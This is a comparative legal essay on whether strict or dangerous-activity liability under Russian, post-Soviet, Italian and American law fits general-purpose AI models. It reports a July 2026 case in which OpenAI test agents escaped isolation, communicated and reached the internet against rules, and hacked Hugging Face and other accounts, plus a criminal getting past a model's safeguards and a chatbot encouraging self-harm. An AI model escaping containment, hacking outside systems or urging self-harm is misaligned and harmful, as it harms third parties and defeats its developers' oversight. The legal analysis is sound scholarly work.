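# Dangerous-activity liability and general-purpose AI models: post-Soviet, continental, French and common-law doctrines compared

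## Liability without fault and the general-purpose model

Strict liability, or liability without fault, makes people pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. In most legal systems it is an exception to fault liability, which common lawyers call negligence and which makes people pay only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Legislators and judges have made this exception mainly for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, but its limits vary between legal systems. Russia and other post-Soviet states put liability on whoever holds a "source of increased danger", such as a car or a high-voltage line. Several continental civil codes contain a general clause on dangerous activities. French courts hold the person who had custody of a thing liable for the damage it did, and American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

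Lawyers disagree about whether any of these rules suits general-purpose AI models, which can serve many unrelated uses, and especially frontier models, the most capable of them. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American law could treat advanced models much as it treats dynamite. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) defends negligence as the better foundation. Lawmakers developed strict liability for locomotives and quarries, and it does not easily fit a technology that one company builds and millions of people then use for purposes the company never chose.

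### What the victim must prove

If a quarry company's blast sends a rock through the roof of a nearby house, the owner must prove damage under every rule, here the broken roof and the cost of repairing it. She must also prove causation, meaning that the rock came from this blast. Finally, she must identify the responsible person, who might be the quarry company, the contractor that laid the charge or the landowner who leased out the site. The rules differ on how the care taken in the blasting affects liability.

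Under fault liability, the owner also has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by using too large a charge or leaving off the heavy mats that hold debris down. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and that a departure from industry standards also counts heavily. But the company holds most of the evidence, and if it did take reasonable care, the owner has to pay for the damage to her roof herself.

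Under a reversed burden of proof, liability still depends on whether the company took sufficient care, but the company must prove that it did once the owner has shown damage, causation and the right defendant. Suppose the explosion destroyed all evidence of how the charge lay in the rock, the blasting log is missing, and the judge finds care and carelessness equally likely. The owner would lose under fault liability but win under a reversed burden. If the log survives and records every proper precaution, the two rules may well give the same result, though some codes demand more of the defendant than ordinary care.

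Under strict liability the log is irrelevant. The company pays if the owner proves damage, causation and the responsible person. Porcaro explains why with the example of blasting, which tunnels and mines need, but which may throw debris somewhere unexpected however carefully the crew works. Most systems still excuse the defendant, wholly or in part, when the victim's own conduct or an extraordinary outside event caused the harm. Strict liability also does not make causation much easier to prove if two quarries fired on the same afternoon and the rock could have come from either. That situation is rare with quarries but may be common with AI models.

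### Why lawmakers gave up fault for some activities

In 1838, when Prussia had barely begun to lay track, its Railway Act made railway companies pay for damage to passengers, goods and bystanders. A company could escape liability only by proving the victim's own fault or an unavoidable external accident, and the dangerous nature of the enterprise did not count as such an accident. Even well-run trains threw sparks and derailed, and passengers could not inspect the brakes or question the signalman. Injured factory workers faced a similar difficulty. To succeed in negligence, they had to show that the employer was to blame, but many machine accidents were nobody's fault or the fault of another worker. Germany in 1884, Britain in 1897 and France in 1898 passed statutes that gave industrial workers compensation without proof of the employer's fault, through compulsory insurance in Germany and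 at the employer's expense in the other two.

Judges often imposed liability without fault for explosives before any statute required it. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), New York's highest court held a canal company liable, without proof of negligence, for stones that its blasting had thrown against a neighbour's house. This result can be justified on the ground that the blaster chooses the activity and takes the profit, while the neighbour gets only the risk and can do little to reduce it. The company can also insure, or pass the cost on in its prices. Having to pay for every accident gives it a reason to consider whether to blast at all, which a court examining its precautions would seldom consider. In all these settings, one identifiable operator ran the dangerous thing, usually at a known place, so victims generally knew whom to sue. The harm was physical, such as a broken limb or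 a burnt barn.

### From training to harm

A general-purpose model goes through more stages before it harms anyone. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, first trains it on an extremely large body of data, including much of the text on the internet. It then improves the model's abilities through further training, some of it on material from a particular field. Ramakrishnan calls such systems foundation models and contrasts them with narrow models, which may drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. Before release, the developer tests the new model and may use it inside the company, so the model can cause harm before any customer uses it.

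Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can train away its safeguards. Intermediate arrangements include release in stages or to approved customers only.

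After release, a deployer may build the model into a service, such as a tutoring program or a customer help desk, and add its own instructions and filters. The developer is often also the deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user then types the request or sets the task. The victim may be the user or someone who has never heard of the model.

A developer decides far less about what its general-purpose model does than a factory owner decides about what the factory makes. Ramakrishnan calls such models "polymathic" and "protean" because they work across many fields and can act as speakers, tools or agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions). The same model may summarise a lease for one customer and look for flaws in software for the next. Before deciding whether "the activity" is dangerous, a judge must therefore establish which activity is meant: training the model, releasing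 it, hosting it, or what the user did with it. Porcaro's proposal might make the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using a model, so that a victim could claim the whole sum from either. The provider and developer of a hosted frontier model are often the same company, but they may be different when the model's weights are open.

German law already has a liability rule for one general-purpose technology, electricity. The operator of a power line is strictly liable for damage from the line, but not for damage from the appliance at the end of it. The comparison is of limited help with AI models because, unlike electric current, a model's output varies with the customer's purpose. If a model drafts a fraudulent letter, it is hard to say whether the harm is more like damage from the line or damage from the appliance.

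The number of parties involved also makes causation harder to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone which system. Even if she does, a developer, a business that retrained the model, an internet intermediary and a user may each blame the others.

Much of the harm, such as stolen data, lost money and mental distress, is of a kind that strict liability has not usually covered. Porcaro concedes that American courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities (an older name for abnormally dangerous ones) by the risk of injury and property damage, but thinks they might stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm. Negligence has a similar limit since, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the general duty of care protects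 persons and property, while narrower duties cover reputation and emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty of care where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving in a way that would be serious wrongdoing in a human being. The choice between fault and strict liability therefore does not settle what counts as damage, and a legislator who changed only the standard of care could leave many of these victims no better off.

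### Four test cases

Four situations bring out these differences, and the doctrines do not treat them alike.

In the misuse case, a criminal with an ordinary account gets past a hosted model's industry-standard safeguards and uses it to help attack a hospital's computer network. The hospital loses access to its records and spends heavily on recovery, and delayed treatment injures one patient. The developer kept control of the model throughout, but the harm came about through someone else's deliberate crime. The danger is real. Porcaro points to Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists hospitals among the institutions that could face greater risk as more capable systems become available.

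In the test-escape case, a developer is testing its own agent when the agent breaks into an outside company. There is no user or deployer, and no third person commits a crime. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the quarry, except that the harm is mostly to data and to the victim's budget. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated negligent development with a similar hypothetical, in which a model writes a computer worm during a capability test and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.

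In the modified-model case, a clinic downloads open weights, retrains the model on its own patient records and uses it to read test results. The model misses a disease and a patient goes untreated. Every system recognises physical injury, and the clinic is easy to find. It is much less clear whether the developer should also be liable. The developer may not know that the clinic exists, and the error might come from the original training, the clinic's changes or a combination of the two. To separate these causes, an expert would need to run the original and retrained models on the same test results, and the answer could still be uncertain.

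In the chatbot case, a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm over a long series of conversations, so the victim is the user, whose own decisions and actions are part of how the injury occurs. American courts already have such suits before them. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs use product liability theories and allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old user's suicide. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a mother after the death of her child Alice, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week before releasing GPT-4o. Under strict liability, she would not need to allege this lack of care. The chatbot's operator may also be someone other than its developer. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*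 (2026) includes the example of a health nonprofit that set up a chatbot to support people with eating disorders and shut it down after users found that it was giving harmful dieting advice.

### The test escape of July 2026

The test-escape case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the open internet. According to its account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation and compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The models were looking for solutions to the test, and no human had directed them to attack anyone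 outside.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first public statement that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. One outside victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the breach.

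Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which its co-founder Thomas Wolf says ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI dates its own security alert to 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a somewhat different account, which Reuters heard from unnamed sources. In that account, OpenAI realised its agent was responsible on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI made contact. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both accounts, Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. For some days, under any standard of liability, Hugging Face could have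 proved its damage but could not have named a defendant.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes another such gap in an incident at RubyGems, a software package repository. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees realised their own AI was behind the incident only after an outside safety group had found the activity.

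A claimant who had to prove fault would have a fair amount of evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules, and that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of this. Claims Journal reports that an independent researcher traced an earlier episode to 13 May, when the agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this fed into the July breach, so it bears more on what OpenAI could have noticed than on causation. The claimant could also point to the decision to test with reduced safeguards. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to talk of an agent acting on its own, because people had chosen to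 switch the safeguards off. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same programme that the attack showed more autonomy than any earlier use of a language model for hacking. The two views are compatible, and a court applying fault liability would ask whether the human decision was reasonable given what the company knew about the models. Under strict liability, it would ask only whether running such a test is the kind of activity that the rule covers.

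Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release.

On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not bring the case itself. The complaint alleges that roughly 700 agents were involved, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit relies on the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to the summary that opens Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also asserts more broadly that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

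## The source of increased danger in Russian and post-Soviet law

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Moscow, the company's lawyers would probably have turned to Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code. It requires anyone whose activity creates increased danger for others to pay for the resulting harm, even without fault. Russian lawyers call the dangerous activity or object a source of increased danger. Its holder, the person in lawful possession of it, is liable.

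Strict liability makes less difference in Russia than it would in the United States, because the ordinary Russian rule already favours the victim. Article 1064 reverses the burden of proof, so someone who has caused harm must pay for it unless he proves that he was not at fault. The Moscow company would not have to find evidence of missed warnings, as an American claimant suing in negligence would. Strict liability under Article 1079 matters when the developer can show that it took proper care and the agents still got out.

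### The elements of Article 1079

The article gives an open list of dangerous activities. *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (Izhaev and Kuteynikov, 2024) lists its examples as the use of vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, atomic energy, explosives and powerful poisons, and construction work. Courts may add other activities, guided by the Supreme Court's ruling of 26 January 2010 on compensation for death and injury. The ruling defines a source of increased danger as any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. It also covers the use, transport and storage of objects and substances with the same property.

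The harm has to come from that dangerous property. If a passenger in a parked car opens the door and injures a pedestrian, the Supreme Court would apply the ordinary fault rule, because the injury did not result from the danger of a moving car.

The holder may be the owner or someone with another lawful title, such as a lease. An employee who drives the firm's lorry is not its holder, so the firm is liable. When a haulier hires out a lorry without a driver, the customer becomes the holder, but if the haulier supplies the driver, it remains liable to third parties.

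Taking every precaution is not a defence, though it can be under the Italian clause on dangerous activities. The holder escapes liability entirely only by proving force majeure or the victim's intent. Force majeure means an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented in the circumstances, such as an earthquake. Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing Liability for Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects giving AI this status, which a developer might claim for a model's unforeseeable decision. He points out that most motorists only vaguely understand how their cars work but are still liable for them. If AI counted as force majeure, in practice nobody would be liable for it.

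The other complete defence, the victim's intent, would defeat many chatbot claims. The Supreme Court's example of such intent is suicide. A parent who sued the holder of a chatbot over a child's suicide would therefore have to show either that the child did not act with intent in the legal sense, perhaps because of age or illness, or that the conversations had produced the intent. Suing for fault instead would not help, because Article 1083 bars compensation in all tort claims for harm the victim intended.

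Gross negligence by the victim has a milder effect. If it contributed to the harm and the holder was not at fault, the court must reduce or refuse the award, but it may not refuse compensation for death or injury. Under this rule, a business that gave an unsupervised AI agent its bank passwords could lose its whole claim, while a hospital patient injured partly through her own gross negligence would keep at least part of hers.

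Under Article 1079, a holder who proves that someone unlawfully took the source out of his possession is not liable, and the taker is liable instead. If the holder was partly to blame, for instance because he left the keys in the car, the court may hold both liable. Laptev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability for Its Work*, would apply the same rule to AI by analogy. The rule would suit the theft of a model's weights, where the developer's liability would depend on how well it had guarded them. But a criminal who gets past the safeguards of a hosted model has taken nothing out of the developer's possession, so the rule does not fit the misuse case.

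If two sources of increased danger interact and injure a third person, their holders are jointly liable. A pedestrian hurt when two cars collide can claim the full sum from the holder of either car, and the holders then divide it between themselves. The ordinary fault rule applies between the holders. Joint liability would help someone injured by the combined behaviour of two companies' AI agents, if both agents qualified as sources of increased danger. A victim who knows that one of two agents did the damage but cannot tell which could not rely on it, because the article requires an interaction.

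### The Soviet codes and the neighbouring countries

The rule dates back to Article 404 of the Russian Soviet code of 1922, which listed railways, trams, factories, dealers in flammable goods, keepers of wild animals and builders. At that time the victim's gross negligence freed the defendant completely. Article 454 of the 1964 code left out the keepers of wild animals and added car owners, and gross negligence became a ground for reducing the award. Both lists consisted largely of types of business. The present article, in force since 1996, lists activities and forces of nature instead, which makes it easier to argue for adding something that belongs to no particular industry.

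Other successor states kept the rule with small changes. Article 948 of the Belarusian code is almost identical to the Russian article. Article 931 of Kazakhstan's code still lists transport organisations, industrial enterprises, building sites and vehicle owners, as the 1964 code did. Ukraine's Article 1187 returns wild animals to the list and adds guard dogs and fighting breeds. All these lists are open-ended too.

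Estonia moved further from the Russian rule. Section 1056 of its Law of Obligations Act applies to a thing or activity that may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due care. An Estonian judge would ask what danger remains after expert precautions, while a Russian judge asks whether people can fully control the activity. Unless another law provides otherwise, the section covers only death, injury, damage to health and damage to things. Hugging Face's costs of investigating a break-in would be hard to fit into any of these categories, whereas Russia's Article 1079 refers simply to harm.

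### Does a frontier model qualify?

The argument for treating a frontier model as a source of increased danger rests on the Supreme Court's test, which is incomplete human control. Developers do not have complete control of frontier models. They train a model and then test it to find out what it will do. In July 2026 OpenAI could not keep its models inside the environment it had built to test them. It would be odd to treat a car as beyond full human control but not such a model.

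Laptev reached the same conclusion in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. He considered it obvious that intelligent robots, and intelligent software without a robot, are sources of increased danger, and thought Russian law already had the rules it needed. He went beyond Article 1079 in wanting every business that uses AI to be liable without fault, with force majeure as its only excuse. Izhaev and Kuteynikov cite several other Russian scholars who would treat AI systems as sources of increased danger, and they accept that driverless vehicles, drones and robot surgeons may qualify. Kazantsev also finds that AI intuitively fits the 2010 definition.

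Neither Kazantsev nor Izhaev and Kuteynikov would extend this to all AI, which ranges from robot vacuum cleaners to armed drones. They leave the decision to the court in each case. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear whether the court should consider the model as a whole or only the use that led to the harm. Nearly all uses of the model as a whole will be harmless, such as summarizing leases, but that need not rule out increased danger, because nearly all car journeys are harmless too. If the court considers only the harmful use, the same model will be a source of increased danger in some cases and not in others, and its developer will find out which only after the harm has occurred.

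The definition also requires the danger to arise because people lack full control. The test-escape case plainly meets this requirement. The misuse case is less clear, since the model did what a person wanted it to do, and the harm came from the criminal's control of it. The hospital would have to argue that the relevant control is the developer's, and that the developer lacked it because its safeguards failed. A Russian court might accept this, but doing so would extend the definition further than moving from cars to a runaway agent would.

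Lawyers also disagree about whether software can be a source of increased danger. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, infer from the official Russian definition of AI that an AI system may have no material form. This revives an old dispute among Soviet jurists. Some held that a source of increased danger was an activity, while others, notably Oktyabr Krasavchikov, held that it was a material object with harmful properties. On the second view, a model could qualify only through a machine it controls, so a chatbot that controls no machine would not qualify. The Supreme Court's definition includes both views and puts activity first. Running a model is an activity whether or not the model is a material object, so the lack of material form should not be decisive.

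Judges may have more difficulty with the kind of harm involved. A car or a high-voltage cable injures people through physical force. Most of the damage in the four test cases comes about through effects on data or on someone's mind, and a judge could reasonably doubt that the code's drafters had such harm in mind. On this point Izhaev and Kuteynikov rely on other scholars and the 2010 ruling, and cite no judgment about AI. Naumov and colleagues list the source of increased danger as one of several existing rules that might apply, including liability for defective products and, by analogy, the rules for harm done by animals, employees and children.

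### Who holds a model?

Even if a model qualifies as a source of increased danger, the victim must identify its holder. Naumov and colleagues name three candidates: the owner of rights in the device, the software developer and the operator who services the system. Laptev starts from the civil code's concept of lawful possession and warns against confusing the holder with the user. A person can benefit from a robot without possessing it, or possess it without using it. Kazantsev would hold the owner liable by default, unless someone proves that others were at fault.

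If the holder is whoever has lawful possession, the holder of a hosted frontier model is probably its developer, because a customer who sends requests over the internet receives a service and never possesses the model. Similarly, a haulier that hires out a lorry with a driver keeps control of the vehicle through its staff and remains liable for it. In the test-escape case there is no customer, and OpenAI would be the holder on any reading. The staff who ran the test would not be holders, for the same reason that the haulier's driver is not.

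The holder is harder to identify when a business builds the model into a help desk or a counselling service, because the business runs the service but does not possess the model. A court that regarded the whole service as the source of danger could treat the business as its holder. If the court regarded the model as the source, the developer would be liable for a service that it did not design.

With open weights the result is reversed. The clinic in the modified-model case has its own copy, runs it on its own machines and has altered it, so the clinic is the holder, like a customer who hires a lorry without a driver. The developer gave up possession voluntarily and would fall outside Article 1079, even if the error came from the original training. A developer could thus escape strict liability by choosing the form of release that gives it the least control over what happens to the model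 afterwards.

Laptev's partial remedy is to treat the developer as a second liable person, because a holder often has no technical means of influencing or predicting what the AI does. The claim against the developer would rest on Article 1095, under which a manufacturer or seller pays for harm from defective goods regardless of fault. But that article applies only to goods and services acquired by a consumer. A clinic that downloads a model for its professional work is not a consumer, so its patient would have difficulty holding the developer liable under Article 1095.

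### Moving strict liability to the developer

Izhaev and Kuteynikov, of Tyumen State University, think Article 1079 places liability on the wrong party. They argue that holders are in effect only users of AI systems, whose safety depends far more on the developers. Liability without fault is supposed to encourage safer behaviour, but it cannot do so if the person who pays has no control over the risk. Making holders liable may also discourage people from buying AI systems, which would hold back the industry.

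These objections are persuasive when the holder has bought a finished system from a manufacturer, like the owner of a driverless car. They are much weaker when a company hosts its own frontier model, because the holder is also the developer, so making the holder pay puts the cost where Izhaev and Kuteynikov want it. The objections apply better to the clinic with its downloaded copy, though the clinic did choose how to retrain the model and what to use it for.

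They propose to replace the holder's liability with a scheme that depends on risk. It would sort AI systems into three groups, according to how autonomous they are and where people use them:

| Group | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk, which the law should ban | The developer, whatever the circumstances, in addition to any penalty for breaking the ban |
| High risk | The developer, without fault |
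| Low risk | Whoever was at fault |

They leave the justification of particular boundaries between the groups to a separate study. Foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, would normally count as low-risk. If someone fine-tunes such a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and uses it in a high-risk product, the resulting system becomes high-risk too. Strict liability could then fall on the developer of the original model or on the company that fine-tuned it, "depending on the specific circumstances", which they do not specify.

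In the modified-model case, the clinic's system for reading test results would very likely be high-risk. The patient could claim compensation without proving fault, but might have to sue both the clinic and the developer to find out which was liable. The misuse and test-escape cases would probably stay under fault liability, because nobody had built a high-risk product on the model. This outcome is strange for the test escape, because the developer has the most control over the risk in that case, and control is why Izhaev and Kuteynikov want developers to pay.

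Their justification for fault liability does not fit frontier models either. They expect low-risk systems to be technically simpler and less autonomous, so that a court can work out who contributed what, but frontier agents are complex and autonomous. A better defence of the exception would start from their remark that even developers find it hard to foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model. That difficulty is a reason not to hold a developer liable for a use someone else chose, as in the misuse case, but it does not excuse a developer whose own test goes wrong.

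How much the exception would disadvantage victims depends on who has to prove fault, and the paper is inconsistent on this. Izhaev and Kuteynikov at one point rely on the Russian presumption of fault, which they say would make a victim's task relatively easy, but in summarising their proposal they refer to the need to prove the defendant's fault. If the presumption remained, a frontier developer would have to produce its test records and show that it had been careful. If the victim had to prove fault, they would be worse off than under the existing Article 1064.

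### The CIS Model Law

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS), which brings together members of parliament from former Soviet republics, took a tougher line in its Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies", adopted on 18 April 2025. IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) reports that parliamentarians from eight countries, including Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, took part in the commission that approved the draft in March. The model law is not binding by itself. It goes to the member parliaments for use in their own legislation, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025), an announcement from the institute that drafted the law.

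Bogustov (2026), in *Trends in Tort Law and CIS Model Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, analyses the liability rules in the CIS model legislation. Article 15 imposes "absolute liability" for harm from high-risk AI technologies, which Bogustov reads as meaning that the victim does not have to prove fault. Owners, developers and operators are jointly liable. The same article provides for joint liability when several AI technologies interact and cause harm, much as Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code does for colliding cars. Article 36 calls for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI activities, so that there is money to pay valid claims.

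Bogustov, who teaches at Grodno in Belarus, concludes that the Model Law in effect equates high-risk AI with a source of increased danger. The law's definition of AI includes the ability to find solutions without a predetermined algorithm, so he argues that the owner, developer or operator of such a system will not always be able to control it fully. Legislators have long used strict liability for machines that cannot always be fully controlled, and he therefore disagrees with scholars who believe that highly autonomous systems need a wholly new kind of liability law. His argument is sound within its limits, but Article 15 also departs from the old rule in Article 1079, which makes the holder liable, by making the developer liable whether or not it still possesses the system.

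That difference would decide the modified-model case. If the clinic's system counted as high-risk, the patient could sue the developer of the open weights for the full loss without having to show whether the error came from the original training or the retraining. The developer could then try to recover a share from the clinic. In the meantime it would bear the risk of alterations it did not know about, made by clinics it did not know, and it might respond by not publishing weights.

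Bogustov calls Article 15 an example of channelling because the legislator names the people who must pay. Channelling usually means placing all liability for a type of accident on one party and freeing the rest. Article 15 instead gives the victim three possible defendants, which is more convenient for her but means that each defendant has to insure against the same accident.

The rule also depends on what counts as high-risk, and Bogustov does not discuss general-purpose models separately. If a parliament classified AI by field of use, a frontier model might fall outside Article 15 until someone used it in medicine or transport. Liability in the test-escape case would then depend on fault again, as under Izhaev and Kuteynikov's scheme. To cover that case, a parliament would have to classify some models as high-risk by their capabilities, before anyone has used them.

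### Kazakhstan's statute and the Russian bills

Kazakhstan passed its own AI law seven months after the Assembly adopted the Model Law, but did not copy Article 15. Under Article 24 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Civil Code governs compensation for damage from AI systems, and other laws govern insurance. Article 8 makes everyone who creates or operates such a system responsible according to their role, but does not specify whether that responsibility requires fault.

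Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, expect owners and possessors to be liable for fault, for example if a lender uses a consumer chatbot to assess creditworthiness. The two lawyers complain that the statute, in force since 18 January 2026, does not define the developer, which makes it hard to divide responsibility between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local company that installs its model and the Kazakh owner of the finished system. They think it is virtually impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for what a system learned in training. They would prefer developers to be strictly liable for defects in a system's architecture, including a lack of built-in safety mechanisms.

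A claimant may not have to wait for that reform. The Civil Code to which Article 24 refers also contains Article 931, on sources of increased danger, and the AI law provides an argument for applying it. The AI law has a category for highly autonomous systems, whose decisions a human cannot correct or cancel. This is close to the lack of full control that is central to the Russian definition. The law's risk levels are less useful to a victim because they measure what would happen if a system broke down or stopped, and a model can work perfectly while a criminal uses it against a hospital. Besides, the owner or possessor decides which level applies.

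In the chatbot case, the claimant could also cite Article 17, which prohibits systems capable of exploiting a person's vulnerability to cause harm. A breach would help show that the operator acted unlawfully, though she would still have to answer the defence of the victim's intent. Kazakh courts have given little guidance so far. Khamidullina and Greshnikov contrast the courts' well-developed case law on personal data leaks with their case law on AI.

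A Russian statute of July 2020 provides for experimental legal regimes, in which companies may try out new technology under special rules. In August 2020 the government took the view that AI did not yet call for radical changes to liability law. Parliament later amended the statute, and lifeinsurance.kz's *Law on insurance of risks from the AI technology use adopted*, citing the news agency TASS, reports that AI developers in these regimes must insure their liability for harm to life, health or property. This insurance provides a source of payment but does not settle who is liable outside the experiments. A much broader bill followed on 18 March 2026, which covers AI from development to use, according to the briefing *The AI Law in Russia*. Unless such a statute includes its own liability rule, a Russian judge would have to decide a case about an escaped AI agent using the Supreme Court's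 2010 definition of a source of increased danger and a list of examples that includes explosives, poisons and building sites.

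## Dangerous activities in other continental codes

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code makes anyone who causes damage through a dangerous activity liable for it, unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the damage. An AI developer could use this defence, at least in theory, whereas Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code does not allow it. Germany has no general rule on dangerous activities. Its parliament imposes strict liability on specific activities through individual statutes, and it has not done so for AI models.

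The choice of legislative technique matters most when a technology is new, because an Italian judge may find an activity dangerous the first time it injures someone, while a German judge has to wait for parliament to legislate.

### The Italian general clause

Giovanni Maria Riccio traces the history of Article 2050 in The Cardozo Electronic Law Bulletin (2025). The drafters of Italy's 1942 civil code took the idea from a 1933 road traffic law and extended it to every activity that could endanger other people. Italy was still largely agricultural, and they wanted to compensate victims without discouraging new industries. They thought full strict liability would be unjust and bad for the economy, so they kept fault as the basis of liability but moved the burden of proof to the defendant. Article 404 of the Soviet code was twenty years older, although Riccio believes that no civil code had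 contained such a rule before Article 2050. The Soviet article did not offer the defence of sufficient care.

Article 2050 covers activities that are dangerous by their nature or because of the means used, but does not list them. Courts at first applied it mainly to activities that a 1931 public security law already restricted, such as making explosives, storing mineral oil and racing cars. From the 1950s the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, accepted other activities as dangerous too. Riccio favours a statistical test, under which an activity is dangerous if it causes many accidents or threatens to cause very serious ones.

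Judges have applied the article to motorcycle and bobsleigh races, a rally of off-road vehicles and a glassworks. In 2009 the Court of Cassation added the sale of tobacco, because tobacco has no use except smoking, which may damage health. But the court refused to apply the article to the operator of a ski facility in 2004, and to the operator of a small playground train in 2024, which anyone nearby could easily see moving. In the ski decision, it distinguished dangerous activities from normally harmless ones that become dangerous because of how people carry them out. The victim of a normally harmless activity has to prove fault under Article 2043, the general Italian rule on torts.

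Offering a general-purpose model looks more like running a ski slope than selling tobacco, because most people who use a chatbot come to no harm, whereas tobacco harms people who use it as the seller intends. But the statistical test also counts the seriousness of possible accidents, so even a small chance of a very large accident could be enough for the activity to count as dangerous.

### What the defendant has to prove

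The defence of suitable measures is harder to establish than its wording suggests. In a decision of 5 May 2023, the Court of Cassation held that a defendant must show that he used every precaution capable of preventing the damage. Showing that he broke no law and observed ordinary prudence is not enough. Riccio adds that these precautions depend on the current state of technology, not on the defendant's means. In a 2022 case about a crate of glass that broke at a glassworks, the owner was liable even though the victim was partly to blame, because the owner had not proved that he had taken every precaution against the crate tipping over, in particular by leaning it on the stand meant for it.

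Conduct by the victim or an outsider releases the defendant only if it rules out with certainty a causal link between the dangerous activity and the harm. An outsider's contribution to the accident is not enough if inadequate precautions made the accident possible. In the misuse case, the hospital could therefore argue that the criminal succeeded only because the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Proof that the safeguards met the industry standard might defeat a negligence claim, but would probably not be enough under Article 2050.

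The developer would do better to deny that hosting a model is a dangerous activity. Riccio takes the ski decision to mean that a business is not dangerous merely because its customers are often careless, and a developer could argue the same about criminal customers. This argument does not help in the test-escape case, which involves no customer. Testing how well a model with reduced safeguards can break into computers is dangerous because of the means employed. The developer would have to show that it had taken every suitable measure, and the victim could ask why the test machines had any route to the internet.

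Scholars disagree about whether this is still fault liability. Some think it is, because the defendant can avoid liability by proving good conduct. Most call it strict liability, as the Court of Cassation did in two 2025 rulings cited in Bonamini's *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Riccio thinks the label matters less than what courts accept as proof, and finds that in practice they have often released the defendant only when an outside event broke the chain of causation. A developer that cannot explain why its model acted as it did would find it very hard to prove such an event.

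### Applying Article 2050 to AI

Italy has already applied Article 2050 to harm that involves no physical force. A 1996 data protection statute extended it to damage from processing personal data, and the 2003 privacy code kept the rule until the EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced it. This precedent is useful for the victims of an escaped agent, whose losses are mostly to data, but it is imperfect because parliament rather than the courts extended the article.

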